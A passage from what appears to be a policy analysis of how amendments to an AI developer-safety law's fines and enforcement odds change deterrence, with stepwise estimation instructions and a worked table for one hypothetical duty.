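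3. Estimate p for each duty under both texts, taking account of changes to definitions, audits, reporting and the enforcer's staff.
4. Estimate the fine a court would probably award, and multiply it by the number of violations it would probably count. If a judge would have awarded $300,000 under either ceiling, the lower ceiling removes nothing.
5. Estimate L under both texts. A smaller fine can also reduce L, for instance by giving shareholders less reason to sue.
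6. Calculate p × (F + L) before and after. The amendment removes deterrence for any gain between the two results.
7. For promises that a developer writes itself, estimate D. If D is lower than both results, the developer would withdraw the promise before either penalty mattered.
8. Multiply the chance that G lies in the affected range by the harm that a violation would do.

The table applies these steps to one hypothetical duty, which the developer cannot remove from its framework. At the start, p is 0.1, the likely fine is $10 million and L is $20 million. G is equally likely to be anything from zero to $5 million, and each violation causes an expected $50 million of harm.

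| Amendment | Gains no longer deterred | Chance that conduct changes | Added expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the fine to $1 million | $2.1–3.0 million | 18% | $9 million |
| Halve p | $1.5–3.0 million | 30% | $15 million |
| Do both | $1.05–3.0 million | 39% | $19.5 million |
| Delete the duty | $0–3.0 million | 60% | $30 million |

With these numbers, halving the chance of punishment weakens deterrence more than cutting the fine by 90 percent, and deleting the duty weakens it most. The order of the top two rows reverses if L is below $8 million. If L were zero, for example, cutting the fine would affect gains from $0.1 million to $1 million, while halving p would affect only those from $0.5 million to $1 million. L is therefore the most important estimate to get right when lawmakers offer a lower fine in exchange for stronger enforcement.
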